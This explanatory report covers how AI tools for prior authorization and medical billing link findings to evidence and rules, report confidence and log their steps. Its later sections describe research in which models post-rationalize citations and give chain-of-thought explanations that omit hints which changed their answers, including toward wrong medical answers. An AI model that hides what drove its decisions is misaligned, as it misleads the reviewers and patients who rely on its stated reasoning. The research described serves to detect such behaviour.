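# Reasoning traceability and confidence reporting in AI for clinical and payer decisions

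## What decisions are these, and what does the AI do in them?

Software built on language models now reads patients' medical records, compares them with clinical guidelines or an insurer's coverage rules, and recommends a finding to a clinician or claims reviewer. Many of these systems attach citations, a written rationale and a confidence level so that a person can check the recommendation before acting on it. Traceability is how well that person can follow a finding back to the evidence and rules behind it. A confidence level is a number or label meant to show how likely the finding is to be right.

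Some of these findings concern treatment decisions, which clinicians make, sometimes with the help of clinical decision support. This is software that advises a clinician during a decision about a particular patient, for instance by warning that two drugs interact. Other findings concern payment decisions, which are made by payers. A payer is a private insurer or a public program such as Medicare, which covers mainly Americans over 65. Payers' checks on individual treatments are called utilization review. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) includes in this term prior authorization (approval before treatment), concurrent review (whether care already under way should continue) and decisions about claims after the provider has delivered the care.

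### From request to appeal

A prior authorization request usually starts in the physician's office, where staff send the payer the treatment and diagnosis codes and the parts of the medical record that justify them. A reviewer working for the payer or a contractor compares these documents with the payer's policy and approves or denies the request.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, is piloting AI-assisted review in six states. CMS's guide to the pilot, the *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026), describes one version of the process in detail. The reviewing company aims to answer a request within three calendar days, or two if the case is urgent. After a refusal, the provider can add documents and resubmit as often as it likes, and can ask for its clinician to speak with the reviewer's.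 A provider may also skip the request, treat the patient and send the bill. Medicare then holds the claim while the reviewer asks for the records, which the provider has 45 days to supply.

CGS, the contractor that handles Medicare claims in Ohio, publishes a set of *WISeR Model Q&As*. The Q&As confirm that billing firms and other vendors may submit requests for a provider, and that the remedy for a refused request is to resubmit it. A formal Medicare appeal is available only after a claim is denied. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers run the plans, patients and providers can appeal a refused request directly.

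### Medical necessity and coverage criteria

By law, Medicare may pay only for care that is "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury. Private insurers apply similar tests, called medical necessity. These standards are too broad to decide most individual cases, so payers write policies for particular treatments. Each policy contains coverage criteria, which are conditions that the patient's record must show are met. Medicare's policies include national coverage determinations and local ones issued by its regional contractors.

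Payers combine coverage criteria with "and" and "or" in different ways. For example, an epidural steroid injection delivers an anti-inflammatory drug into the space around the spinal nerves. UnitedHealthcare, in a commercial policy effective from June 2026, covers it for radicular back pain (pain that travels along a nerve root, often down a leg) that has not responded to at least four weeks of conservative treatment. Cohere Health, a company that reviews requests for insurers, has a policy titled *Epidural Steroid Injections (ESI)* (2024), in which one route to approval requires more than six weeks of failed care, including physical therapy. Five weeks of failed treatment would meet UnitedHealthcare's minimum duration but not the one for that route.

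An invented case will make the structure easier to see. A physician asks a payer to authorize a lumbar epidural steroid injection, and the payer's policy has three criteria:

- A: a clinician has diagnosed radicular pain.
- B: the pain has lasted four weeks.
- C: four weeks of conservative care, such as physiotherapy or painkillers, have failed.

The record documents A and B. For C it holds only a referral to physiotherapy, with no note that the patient attended.

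So the record doesn't show whether C was met. The patient may have attended every session at a clinic whose notes never reached the file, or may never have gone. The accurate finding is "not documented", because "met" and "not met" would both be guesses. The payer's procedure determines whether it then refuses the request or asks for the missing notes.

This policy is far simpler than a real one. CGS's *Spinal Pain Management* summarizes Medicare's local coverage determination L39015 for the same injection. Medicare also requires imaging that agrees with the examination, pain severe enough to greatly affect the patient's life or function, and a score for pain or function on an objective scale before treatment and on the same scale at each follow-up. The physician must guide the needle with CT or fluoroscopy, with narrow exceptions, and the patient should be in a rehabilitation or home exercise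 program. The March 2026 version of CMS's guide adds a limit of four sessions per spinal region in twelve months and a list of contraindications.

Criterion C is looser in the real rule. A patient with four weeks of pain who cannot tolerate conservative care also qualifies, and pain from acute shingles that resists conservative care is exempt from the four-week wait. An agent applying Medicare's determination would have to search for evidence that the patient could not tolerate conservative care, as well as evidence that it failed, before reporting a gap.

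The gap, at least, is realistic. CMS's *WISeR Prior Authorization Reason Codes and Statements* (2026) includes a standard reason for refusing these injections, code WM044, that applies when the record does not document four weeks of pain with failed or intolerable conservative care.

The rules also change. Noridian's *Epidural Steroid Injections for Pain Management (L39240)* (2026), a notice from another Medicare contractor, reworded the test for repeat injections, effective April 9, 2026. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has since told its members that version 6.0 of the CMS guide changes the documentation requirements for epidural injections. So a finding that cites "the Medicare rule" without a version and a date is hard to check a few months later.

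### How many requests, and how many refusals

Missing documents make the denial statistics harder to interpret. KFF, a health policy research organization, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* that insurers denied 4.1 million of those requests, or 7.7%. Patients and providers appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but 80.7% of the appeals overturned the original decision.

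Successful appeals do not show that four denials in five were wrong. AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), a guide to the research, explains that people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal, and that some appeals succeed because they include fuller documentation. In the invented case, if the physician appealed and enclosed notes of four weeks of failed physiotherapy, the payer would reverse its refusal, even though the first reviewer had read the file correctly. AcademyHealth prefers a figure from the health department's inspector general, whose 2022 audit of a random sample found that 13% of Medicare Advantage denials were for services that met Medicare's coverage rules.

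Newer figures cover more kinds of insurance. A federal rule now requires many payers to publish their denial rates, and MedCity News (2026) reports KFF's analysis of 14 insurers with about 71 million enrollees. In 2025 they denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care (private plans within the public program for people on low incomes) and 18% in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. These rates cover only standard requests, so the 12% does not establish a rise from 7.7%. The data also don't separate types of service, so they can't show how often insurers refuse an epidural injection. AcademyHealth places most prior authorization in commercial plans outside these programs, and those plans publish almost nothing.

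Traditional Medicare, which pays providers directly, rarely uses prior authorization. It made about one decision for every 50 beneficiaries in 2024, compared with nearly two for every Medicare Advantage enrollee. The American Medical Association's 2024 survey put the load at 39 requests per physician per week, taking 13 hours of physician and staff time. The association campaigns against the way insurers use prior authorization, so its figures warrant some caution, but AcademyHealth found that every available estimate of the burden was large. This workload helps explain why both insurers and physicians want software to do the reading.

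### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Given a question and some pages of a patient's record, it produces an answer by predicting one fragment of text at a time. The model learns general medical knowledge in training but ordinarily nothing about the particular patient, so the surrounding software has to include the record in the model's input.

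Medical records can run to thousands of pages, and the relevant facts may be on only a few of them. In retrieval, a search program selects the passages that best match a query and adds them to the model's input. If the search misses a relevant page, the model answers without it, and the answer may read as smoothly as if the page had been included.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, such as a search or a calculation. Other software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. In the invented case, an agent might open the policy and list the three criteria, find the diagnosis in a consultation note, and use two dates to calculate how long the pain has lasted. It would then search for "physiotherapy" and find the referral. A thorough agent would search again for attendance notes, a discharge letter or prescriptions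 for painkillers, and would report C as undocumented only if those searches found nothing. The agent's trace is the log of what it searched, retrieved, computed and wrote.

The trace matters even when the outcome is right. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents on 47 simulated cases built from real patient-advocacy files. Agents had to get care or equipment for a patient by contacting insurers, clinics and suppliers, and a program checked each action for permission and evidence as it happened. Across 14 models and 1,974 runs, agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs, but broke a rule in 254 of those (28%). Of the 254, 126 included an action or message that lacked evidence. These agents acted for patients, so the percentage does not transfer to payer reviews, but it does show that grading only the final answer will overrate an agent.

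### Four jobs for the software

AI does several jobs in this work, and each can go wrong in its own way. The simplest is extracting a fact from the record, such as a physician's referral of the patient to physiotherapy on a certain date. A reviewer can check that by opening one page. Matching the fact to a criterion takes judgment. If an agent finds the referral and reports criterion C as met, it has extracted the fact correctly but matched it wrongly, and the citation will still lead to a genuine document.

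Drafting turns findings into a request, a denial letter or an appeal. A fluent draft can introduce a fact that isn't in the file, such as "the patient completed a course of physiotherapy". Recommending combines the findings on all the criteria into a proposal to approve, to deny or to pass the file to a person. An error in any earlier job carries through to the recommendation.

Providers and payers may each run such software on the same record. According to Mello and colleagues, providers' tools gather documentation, fill in insurers' forms and help draft appeals, while insurers' tools often determine whether a patient meets the requirements and generate recommendations and letters. They see promise in automating clearly allowable approvals, since payers approve most requests anyway, but want the highest scrutiny for tools that could falsely signal that a request is not approvable. This seems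 right for the patient, who can lose access to treatment through an erroneous denial, whereas an erroneous approval costs the payer money.

It is hard to establish how much of this is happening. The best figures for insurers that Mello and colleagues cite come from a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators. Of the large health insurers surveyed in 16 states, 84% used AI for some operational purpose, 56% for utilization management broadly defined, 44% for deciding claims and 37% for prior authorization. The survey is two years old, and the field is changing quickly. It also counts insurers rather than decisions, so an insurer that tried one tool on one service counts the same as one that runs every request through a model.

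There is no comparable figure for providers, only surveys of opinion. AJMC's *Survey Reveals Clinician Confidence Around Using AI in PA Process* (2025) describes two. Cohere Health, which sells AI for prior authorization, surveyed 200 clinicians and office staff and reported that 99% of the clinicians had confidence in the technology. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,000 physicians, and three in five worried that insurers' use of AI was increasing denials. Neither survey shows how many practices use these tools or how well they work.

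### Why a reviewer wants a link and a confidence level

Mello and colleagues observe that insurance staff who work on claims often lack clinical training and work under extreme time pressure. Reviewers in that position cannot reread every record, but they can use a link to find the relevant part and a confidence level to help decide how carefully to check it.

Either can mislead the reviewer. In the invented case, the link from "conservative care failed" to the referral opens a real page in the right patient's file, and a hurried reviewer may take the page's existence as proof of the claim. A link can also lead to a passage that supports the claim but that the model didn't use to reach it. Links also point only to what the agent found. If the agent didn't read a physiotherapy discharge letter in a scanned attachment, every citation in the recommendation can be accurate while the finding on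 C is out of date.

A reviewer who sees a confidence level first needs to know which statement it applies to. The same evidence supports "the record does not document C", "the patient did not complete four weeks of care" and "the payer should refuse this request" to very different degrees. A single "95% confident" at the top of the screen does not show which of these the system scored. The number may also be poorly calibrated, for example if findings scored at 95% are right only 80% of the time. Even a well-calibrated 95% for the claim that the record does not document C does not tell the reviewer whether the patient ever went to physiotherapy.

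## What does it mean to link a finding to its evidence?

A reviewer who opens a link and finds a real page has checked only one of five things that "traceable" can mean. A finding can have some of them and lack the others:

- The source exists. The cited document is in this patient's file and contains the quoted words.
- The passage supports the claim. This is citation support.
- The model used the passage in producing the claim. This is citation faithfulness.
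- The agent found the evidence that the decision needed. Evidence coverage is the share of it that the agent found and reported.
- The agent applied the right rule, in the version in force on the relevant date.

### How the five come apart

In the invented case, if an agent cites the referral as proof of criterion C, the source exists but doesn't support the claim. The referral's sentence, "Refer to physiotherapy for lumbar radicular pain", would fully support the narrower claim that the physician referred the patient. Whether a citation supports a claim therefore depends on the wording of the claim as well as on the passage.

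Support also comes in degrees. A note of two physiotherapy sessions in one week supports "the patient attended physiotherapy" but not "four weeks of conservative care failed". Partial support is common even when quotations are exact. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached verbatim quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%.

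The model can also fabricate a quotation that fully supports a claim. For example, it might attribute "completed six weeks of physiotherapy without relief" to a note that doesn't contain those words.

Citation faithfulness, meaning whether the model actually relied on the source it cites, is harder to check. Suppose the file does contain a physiotherapy discharge letter, and the agent correctly cites it for C. The model may have decided on "met" because someone ticked a box on the request form, and added the citation afterwards. The citation looks the same either way, so telling the difference takes an experiment, such as removing the letter and running the model again. The finding is correct for this patient in both cases, because the letter establishes C, but a model that relied on the tick could also answer "met" for a patient whose file has no letter.

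Accurate citations can still leave a gap in the evidence. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates tasks for agents that handle prior authorization and care management. In one task, a 67-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer needs a whole-body scan, for which the payer requires four documents. Two are in the packet. The pathology report is in the provider's files, but nobody has attached it, and a statement of how the scan would affect treatment doesn't exist yet. An agent could cite the two attached documents accurately and still send an incomplete request. The payer's list shows what is missing in this case, but most facts in a record have no such list. To measure evidence coverage for those facts, a person has to read the file and mark what the agent should have found.

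The rule behind a finding can also be out of date. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from cancer care. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan. The 2025 edition dropped that recommendation after the drug's US approval for urinary tract cancers was withdrawn. An agent that cites the 2024 edition can quote it exactly in support of a recommendation that is no longer current.

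Even a version label may not show which text a finding cites. Noridian labeled its April 9 change to the test for repeat epidural injections "R4". The old test required at least 50% sustained improvement for at least three months. A week later, Noridian posted another notice for the same policy, also labeled R4, which listed only a repaired link in the bibliography. The second change was harmless, but a finding that cites "L39240, R4" could refer to either text. A system can avoid this ambiguity by storing the effective date and the criterion's wording.

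### Building the links step by step

A system can build these links as it works, instead of asking the model to add citations to a finished answer. Someone first has to split the policy into criteria. Chen and colleagues store each criterion with its wording copied from the policy, the section and version it came from, and the relevant facts in the patient's chart. They also record whether all of the listed items must hold or any one is enough.

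Splitting a rule into separate criteria can be difficult. CGS's summary of the Medicare rule puts the four weeks of pain and the three alternatives (failed conservative care, inability to tolerate it, or shingles) into one sentence, joined by one "and" and two "or"s with no brackets. Whoever turns this into a checklist must decide which alternatives also require four weeks of pain. The sentence exempts shingles from the four-week wait, so the sensible reading is that the other two alternatives require it. A mistake in the checklist would affect every patient, but a clinician needs to review it only once per policy version.

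Next, the agent searches the record for each criterion separately, using several queries for a criterion such as C. The model then judges one criterion at a time, choosing from a fixed set of answers that must include an option such as "not documented". Chen and colleagues similarly classify documents as sufficient, present but insufficient, or absent. One of their examples of an insufficient document is a therapy evaluation that lacks standardized scores or measurable goals. The referral in the invented case is similar because it concerns the right treatment but lacks the information the policy requires.

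For each "met" or "not met", the system attaches an exact span of text. One method is to number the sentences in the record and have the model choose numbers. Software then copies the words, so the model can't misquote them. Another is to have the model write out the quotation and a program search for it in the source. Strict matching would reject an accurate quotation because of a line break, so the program may need to standardize the formatting of both texts first. *EviGen* (2026), a paper on clinical rationales that cite a patient's notes, describes a program that converts both texts to lower case, collapses runs of spaces and line breaks, and accepts a quotation whose similarity score is at least 90 out of 100.

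That threshold allows typing differences in roughly 5–10% of the characters, but it can also let through a change of meaning. If a note reads "patient has not completed four weeks of physiotherapy" and the model leaves out "not", the misquotation scores about 92 and passes.

A fixed rule then combines the judgments. *Advancing Healthcare Automation* (Pandey, Amod and Shivang, 2024) describes one that allows for missing information. Where a policy requires every criterion, a single "false" makes the result false, even if other information is missing. If no criterion is false but at least one is undocumented, the result is "no information". Where any one of several criteria is enough, a single "true" makes the result true. In the invented case, A and B are true and C has no information, so the overall result is "no information". If ordinary code applies the rule, the system can't report C as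 undocumented and still recommend approval.

Finally, the system logs each step, recording the policy version, the searches, the passages they returned, the judgments and the model version. The log matters most for a finding like the one on C. "Not documented" has no passage to cite because it means that no such passage exists. A reviewer can assess it only by seeing what the agent searched for and which files it opened.

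### What FHIR Provenance and AuditEvent store

Standard formats exist for part of this log. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard for exchanging health data, published by the standards body HL7. It divides data into units called resources, such as a lab observation, a document or a care plan. Two kinds of resource are used to track the others.

HL7's *Resource Provenance* defines a record of how a piece of data came about. Its "target" is the resource created or changed, usually in a particular version. Its "agents" are those responsible, which in FHIR can be people, organizations or devices. Its "entities" are the things used in the work, each with a role such as "source" or "quotation". Other fields record the activity, its time, the policy it followed and a digital signature. For the finding on C, the target would be the finding itself, the agents would be the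 AI system and any nurse who reviewed its output, and the entities would include the referral and the payer's policy.

Most of these fields are optional. HL7 requires only a target and at least one agent, so a valid Provenance record may list no sources. An entity points to a whole document or other resource and has no standard field for identifying a sentence within it. To send a reviewer to the exact line, a system has to store its location separately.

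HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* covers events such as a login, a search or a change to the software's configuration. It stores who did what, where, when and why, along with the parameters of a search and whether the event succeeded. HL7 asks every system involved to write its own entry, because a missing or conflicting entry can reveal a security problem. Servers would generally not allow entries to be changed or deleted.

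An AuditEvent could therefore show that the agent searched the file for "physiotherapy", which is the kind of evidence a finding of "not documented" needs. But HL7 intends these records for security, privacy and records staff, not for direct use by clinicians. A claims reviewer would probably need a readable report drawn from them.

HL7 is also drafting rules specifically for AI, called *AI Transparency on FHIR*. The working version requires a label on every resource that AI has influenced, even if AI produced only one element. The label doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician checked the resource. A fuller Provenance record, with the model's name and version, the prompt, the input data and the human reviewer, is optional. A reviewer could learn from such a record that a discharge letter was never among the model's inputs, which would explain why the agent missed it.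 If the letter was among the inputs, the record still wouldn't show whether the model used it or whether it supports the claim.

### A 2024 pipeline, and how a wrong item can hide

Pandey and colleagues at the company RISA Labs tested their pipeline when few researchers had applied language models to prior authorization. They paired de-identified hospital discharge summaries, averaging about 300 sentences each, with public coverage guidelines in cardiology and oncology. Three reviewers judged each pair, drawn from a group of ten with six to ten years' experience of prior authorization. They marked each checklist item true, false or lacking information and highlighted the evidence, and the majority answer became the reference. This produced 281 checklists with 4,577 items.

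For each item, a small search model picked the 20 sentences most similar to it. A language model sorted these into supporting, contradictory and irrelevant evidence, and a further call to the model gave the judgment. The design runs this process ten times, takes the majority answer and reports the share of runs that agreed as a confidence score. GPT-4, then a leading model, judged 86.2% of the items correctly, but the sentences it selected contained on average 67% of the words that human annotators had highlighted. One sentence is often enough to judge an item, which may explain how the model could judge correctly while missing some of the highlighted text.

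The study's other headline figure, 95.6% for the overall checklist judgment, is GPT-4's accuracy at combining answers it was given, not the accuracy of the whole pipeline on patients' records. Pandey and colleagues made 4,500 synthetic sub-checklists, assigned answers to the items at random, and asked the model to combine them. Ordinary code can do this step without error once someone has identified the "and"s and "or"s. Pandey and colleagues similarly concluded that the model could identify them once, when the guideline is prepared, and a program could do the rest at a much lower cost.

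An overall judgment can still be right when an item is wrong. One of the study's checklists is Medicare's rule for therapeutic footwear, which requires diabetes and at least one of six foot conditions. Suppose a patient has diabetes, a past foot ulcer and poor circulation. If the agent misses the ulcer but finds the poor circulation, it still reaches the right answer. If a patient doesn't have diabetes, the answer is no, whatever the agent concludes about the feet.

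When a policy requires every criterion and the patient meets them all, one wrong judgment on any criterion makes the overall decision wrong. If a system judged each criterion correctly 86.2% of the time and its errors were independent, it would make no errors in 64% of cases with three criteria and 26% of cases with nine, which is about the average number in the payer reviews that Chen and colleagues built. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these percentages are a rough guide.

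A wrong reason can do harm even when the decision is right. If an agent correctly withholds approval but names the wrong criterion as undocumented, the physician will send the wrong notes and face a second refusal.

### The decision-basis contract

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter version of this design for checking whether a doctor's notes support the services on a medical bill, under a fee catalog modeled on Germany's. The "contract" specifies what each part of the software may decide and what it must record.

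The rule layer is ordinary code. It looks for the catalog release that was in force on the date of treatment. If it doesn't find exactly one, it returns "not evaluable" without calling the model. Otherwise it checks that the release contains every billed code, that the total quantity of each is within the maximum, and that no two codes on the bill exclude each other.

The second layer is a language model that checks whether the notes support each billed item that has a rule. It receives the notes, the code and quantity, and the rule's description and documentation requirements. It must return "supported", "contradicted" or "required information missing", along with an explanation, quotations and a list of missing details. The prompt states that the absence of a contradiction alone is not positive evidence.

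A program then keeps only the quotations that occur verbatim in the notes and contain at least one letter or digit. If an answer of "supported" or "contradicted" has no quotations left, the program replaces it with "decision basis incomplete" but keeps a record of the model's original answer. It also enters "decision basis incomplete" if the model times out or returns an invalid response. An answer of "required information missing" needs no quotation.

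Each entry implies an outcome for the bill, and the highest one on this list decides the case:

1. Not supported: the bill breaks a rule, or the notes contradict an item.
2. Not evaluable: no single rule applies, or the model's assessment failed or lacked a valid quotation.
3. Insufficient documentation: a required detail is missing.
4. Supported: every check passed and the notes support every item.

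For the injection request, the contract would return "insufficient documentation", because the notes support A and B but lack the information for C. If the file contained the sentence "patient never attended physiotherapy", the outcome would be "not supported" if the model quoted it, and "not evaluable" if the model gave the same answer without a quotation.

Hölter and colleagues call this design fail-closed because the system withholds "supported" when a check fails or the evidence is missing. For a bill, the result is a late payment. But a patient has to wait for treatment while a prior authorization request is unresolved, so a payer using the same design would need a quick way to turn "insufficient documentation" into a request for the missing notes.

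### Results on 36 synthetic cases

Hölter and colleagues tested the contract on 36 short German cases containing 83 billed items. Claude Fable 5 drafted the cases and two of the researchers edited them. Nine cases had no problems, eight depended on the catalog's rules, nine contained a contradiction and ten lacked required information. The team ran four open-weight models on local computers, once in each of three arrangements. The first was the full contract, and the second was the contract without the documentation requirements. The third was a simple baseline, in which the model received the whole catalog and all the instructions in a single prompt and decided everything itself.

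The table gives the number of correct outcomes out of 36, with the number of bills wrongly accepted as supported in parentheses.

| Model | Full contract | Without documentation requirements | Single-prompt baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 (0) | 31 (2) | 35 (0) |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 (5) | 20 (10) | 19 (14) |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 (0) | 31 (3) | 32 (2) |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 (1) | 32 (1) | 32 (0) |

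The baseline did better than the full contract with two of the four models, clearly so with Gemma 4. Across all four models, the baseline was right 118 times out of 144 and the contract 111 times. The contract wrongly accepted fewer bills, 6 compared with 16, but MedGemma accounts for nearly all of that difference. Each model was run only once, so a gap of one or two cases is weak evidence of a real difference.

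The small catalog may have helped the baseline, because its 28 entries across two releases can fit in one prompt. Hölter and colleagues leave open how well the baseline would perform with a much larger set of rules.

Across both versions of the contract, the quotation test also blocked 21 of the models' answers, 19 of which were correct. In one case, the notes explicitly stated that an examination had not taken place. Gemma 4 correctly answered "contradicted" but supplied no quotation, so the outcome became "not evaluable" when it should have been "not supported".

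The clearest benefit came from stating in the prompt what the notes must contain. Of the 14 items that lacked required information, Gemma 4 recognized 13 with these documentation requirements and 7 without them. MedGemma went from 0 to 5, Qwen3 14B from 11 to 14 and Qwen3 4B from 11 to 12. This bears directly on criterion C, where the agent must notice missing information. However, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 4B got more whole cases right without the requirements. Hölter and colleagues suspect that the requirements' terse wording is the reason. One requirement describes a wound as "small, superficial, uncomplicated", without making clear whether the notes must mention all three or whether these are examples.

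In another case, a bill included the billing code "I1", which isn't in the catalog. Under the baseline, Qwen3 14B recorded that no rule applied to that item but still declared the whole bill supported. Under the contract, code applies the fixed order of outcomes to the entries, so the same bill came out as "not evaluable". The test shows no general gain in accuracy, so the argument for the contract is that a reviewer can see which entry decided a case. Hölter and colleagues have not yet tried it with human reviewers.

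### Why a verbatim quotation can be irrelevant

The quotation test shows only that the quoted words appear in the notes. Hölter and colleagues point out that even a single matching letter or digit would pass. In the invented case, an agent could report C as met and quote "physiotherapy" from the referral, or "four weeks" from a sentence about how long the pain had lasted. An exact quotation can also reverse the meaning of its source. For example, an agent could quote "completed four weeks of physiotherapy" from a note that reads "patient has not completed four weeks of physiotherapy".

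Requiring whole-sentence quotations would catch the missing "not", but it wouldn't help with the referral, which is a complete and accurate sentence about something else. A person or a program has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model for this, which saw only the question, the claim and its quotations. On a sample of 70 claims, its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators. Such a model should reject "Refer to physiotherapy for lumbar radicular pain" as evidence for the claim "four weeks of conservative care failed".

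## Does the stated reasoning show what produced the decision?

A quotation can be genuine and support the claim even if the model didn't use it to produce the claim. The model may have generated the answer first and found a suitable passage afterwards. It can also write a sensible rationale after generating the answer.

### How a citation can follow the answer

When a citation comes at the end of a sentence, the model has already written the claim that the citation is meant to support. That claim may have come from the cited passage, another passage, the request itself or general knowledge acquired in training. In the invented case, the finding on C could come from a ticked box on the request form even if the model cites a physiotherapy discharge letter.

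Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe systems in which a model writes an answer and a separate search then finds documents to cite for it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved passages.) Such citations can't reflect how the model reached its answer. Citations might do so if the model has the passages in its input and writes the answer and citations together, but this isn't guaranteed.

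Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation: the document is among those retrieved for the model, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One retrieved document confirms this and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers from memory and then cites the confirming document, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization. A model that only matches words might equally cite the document about nightlife.

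The causal effect of a cited document on a model's statement is hard to observe, but a researcher can test two consequences that should follow if the citation is accurate. If someone alters the relevant information in the document, the model should change its statement or reach it another way, such as from a different document. If someone adds irrelevant material, the model should keep the same citation as long as its answer doesn't change.

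### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant material affects the citations of Command R+, a model that the AI company Cohere (unrelated to Cohere Health) built to answer with citations. The model first answered general questions from Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked again. The phrase alone is not evidence for anything, so if the model cites the altered document, it probably chose the citation by matching words.

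Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document the model hadn't cited before, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else. These percentages cover only the runs in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which were 63–70% of the total.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with a control that the original lacked. They point out that a model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words. So they also ran each case with no planting and subtracted:

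attributable rate = share citing the passage with planted words − share citing it without them

Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. It received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They took four consecutive words from a sentence in the model's answer, added them to another passage, and checked whether the matching sentence in the new answer cited that passage. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. After they copied "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

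For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and Khan and Bhuyan had switched off the randomness in the model's output, so it gives its original answer again. The control matters much more for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. When a citation anywhere in the answer counted, the model cited 79–90% of these passages after planting. This doesn't show that planting had an effect, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited, which makes the control rate 100%. When they counted only citations for the matching sentence, the attributable rate was 11–20%.

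The table gives the attributable rates, in percent, for passages the answer did not cite. The base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The other three are search agents trained from it by rewarding correct final answers.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
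| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The base model's rates are far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of passage. The control can't explain the gap because it subtracts nothing here. The two studies used different models and different rules for choosing the planted words, and Wallat and colleagues left out runs in which the phrase didn't reappear, which tends to raise the percentage. The rates also range from 2.9% to 14.8% within one model, which is another reason not to treat any of these figures as a general error rate.

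Training agents on correct answers did not measurably improve the faithfulness of their citations. Search-R1 and ReSearch were statistically indistinguishable from the base model, and R-Search was clearly worse on one question set, by 3 percentage points. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a small improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same passages and turned off the agents' own searching, so the study doesn't show how the agents cite when they search for themselves. They attribute the result to the reward, which depended on the answer and did not penalize wrong citations. A payer that trained an agent only to match past determinations would have little reason to expect faithful citations.

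### What a moved citation means

In the Heath Ledger case, the model may well have used the Ledger article for its first answer, then followed the copied words to the other passage on the second run. The probe shows directly that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites, but it is weaker evidence that the original citation was unfaithful. The altered passage also now contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer only from the passages could be following instructions by citing it. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility but haven't checked it by hand.

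Findings from trivia questions also may not carry over to medical records. A model can learn in training who played the Joker, but not whether a particular patient attended physiotherapy. If a fact about the patient didn't come from the cited passage, it more likely came from elsewhere in the input, such as the request form. For facts about the policy, memory is a real risk, because the model may have been trained on an older version and could apply it while citing the current one. Sensitivity to wording matters too, because clinicians often copy text between notes, and the same phrase can appear in a dozen places with different dates.

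Altering the source is a more direct test. A payer's test team could copy the file and change "no relief after five weeks" in the discharge letter to "full relief after five weeks". If the agent still reports C as met and still cites the letter, something other than the letter's content produced the finding. Deleting the letter is less informative, because the agent may have used it and still be able to reach the same answer from other evidence in the file.

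### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Because a model predicts each fragment from the text so far, the chain of thought can affect the answer, but it may leave out other things that also affected it.

Researchers test this by asking a model a question, asking it again with a hint pointing to a particular option, and keeping the cases in which the answer switches to that option. The hint very probably caused the switch, so an explanation that doesn't mention it leaves out a decisive factor.

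Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is the best-known study of this type. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* describes the six kinds of hint the study gave models, which ranged from a Stanford professor's opinion to an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Claude's explanations were longer when they left the hint out, averaging 2,064 tokens (word fragments) against 1,439, so a reviewer can't assume that a detailed explanation is complete. Techzine's *Transparency in AI reasoning process falls short* describes a response in which the hint pointed to a wrong medical answer and the model built an elaborate argument for that answer without mentioning the hint.

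Those models are now old. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned it. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option on 74% of questions, Claude 4.1 Opus on 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 85%. Without hints, the three had answered 86–92% of the questions correctly. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. The researchers searched for set phrases to detect mentions, so they may have missed subtle ones.

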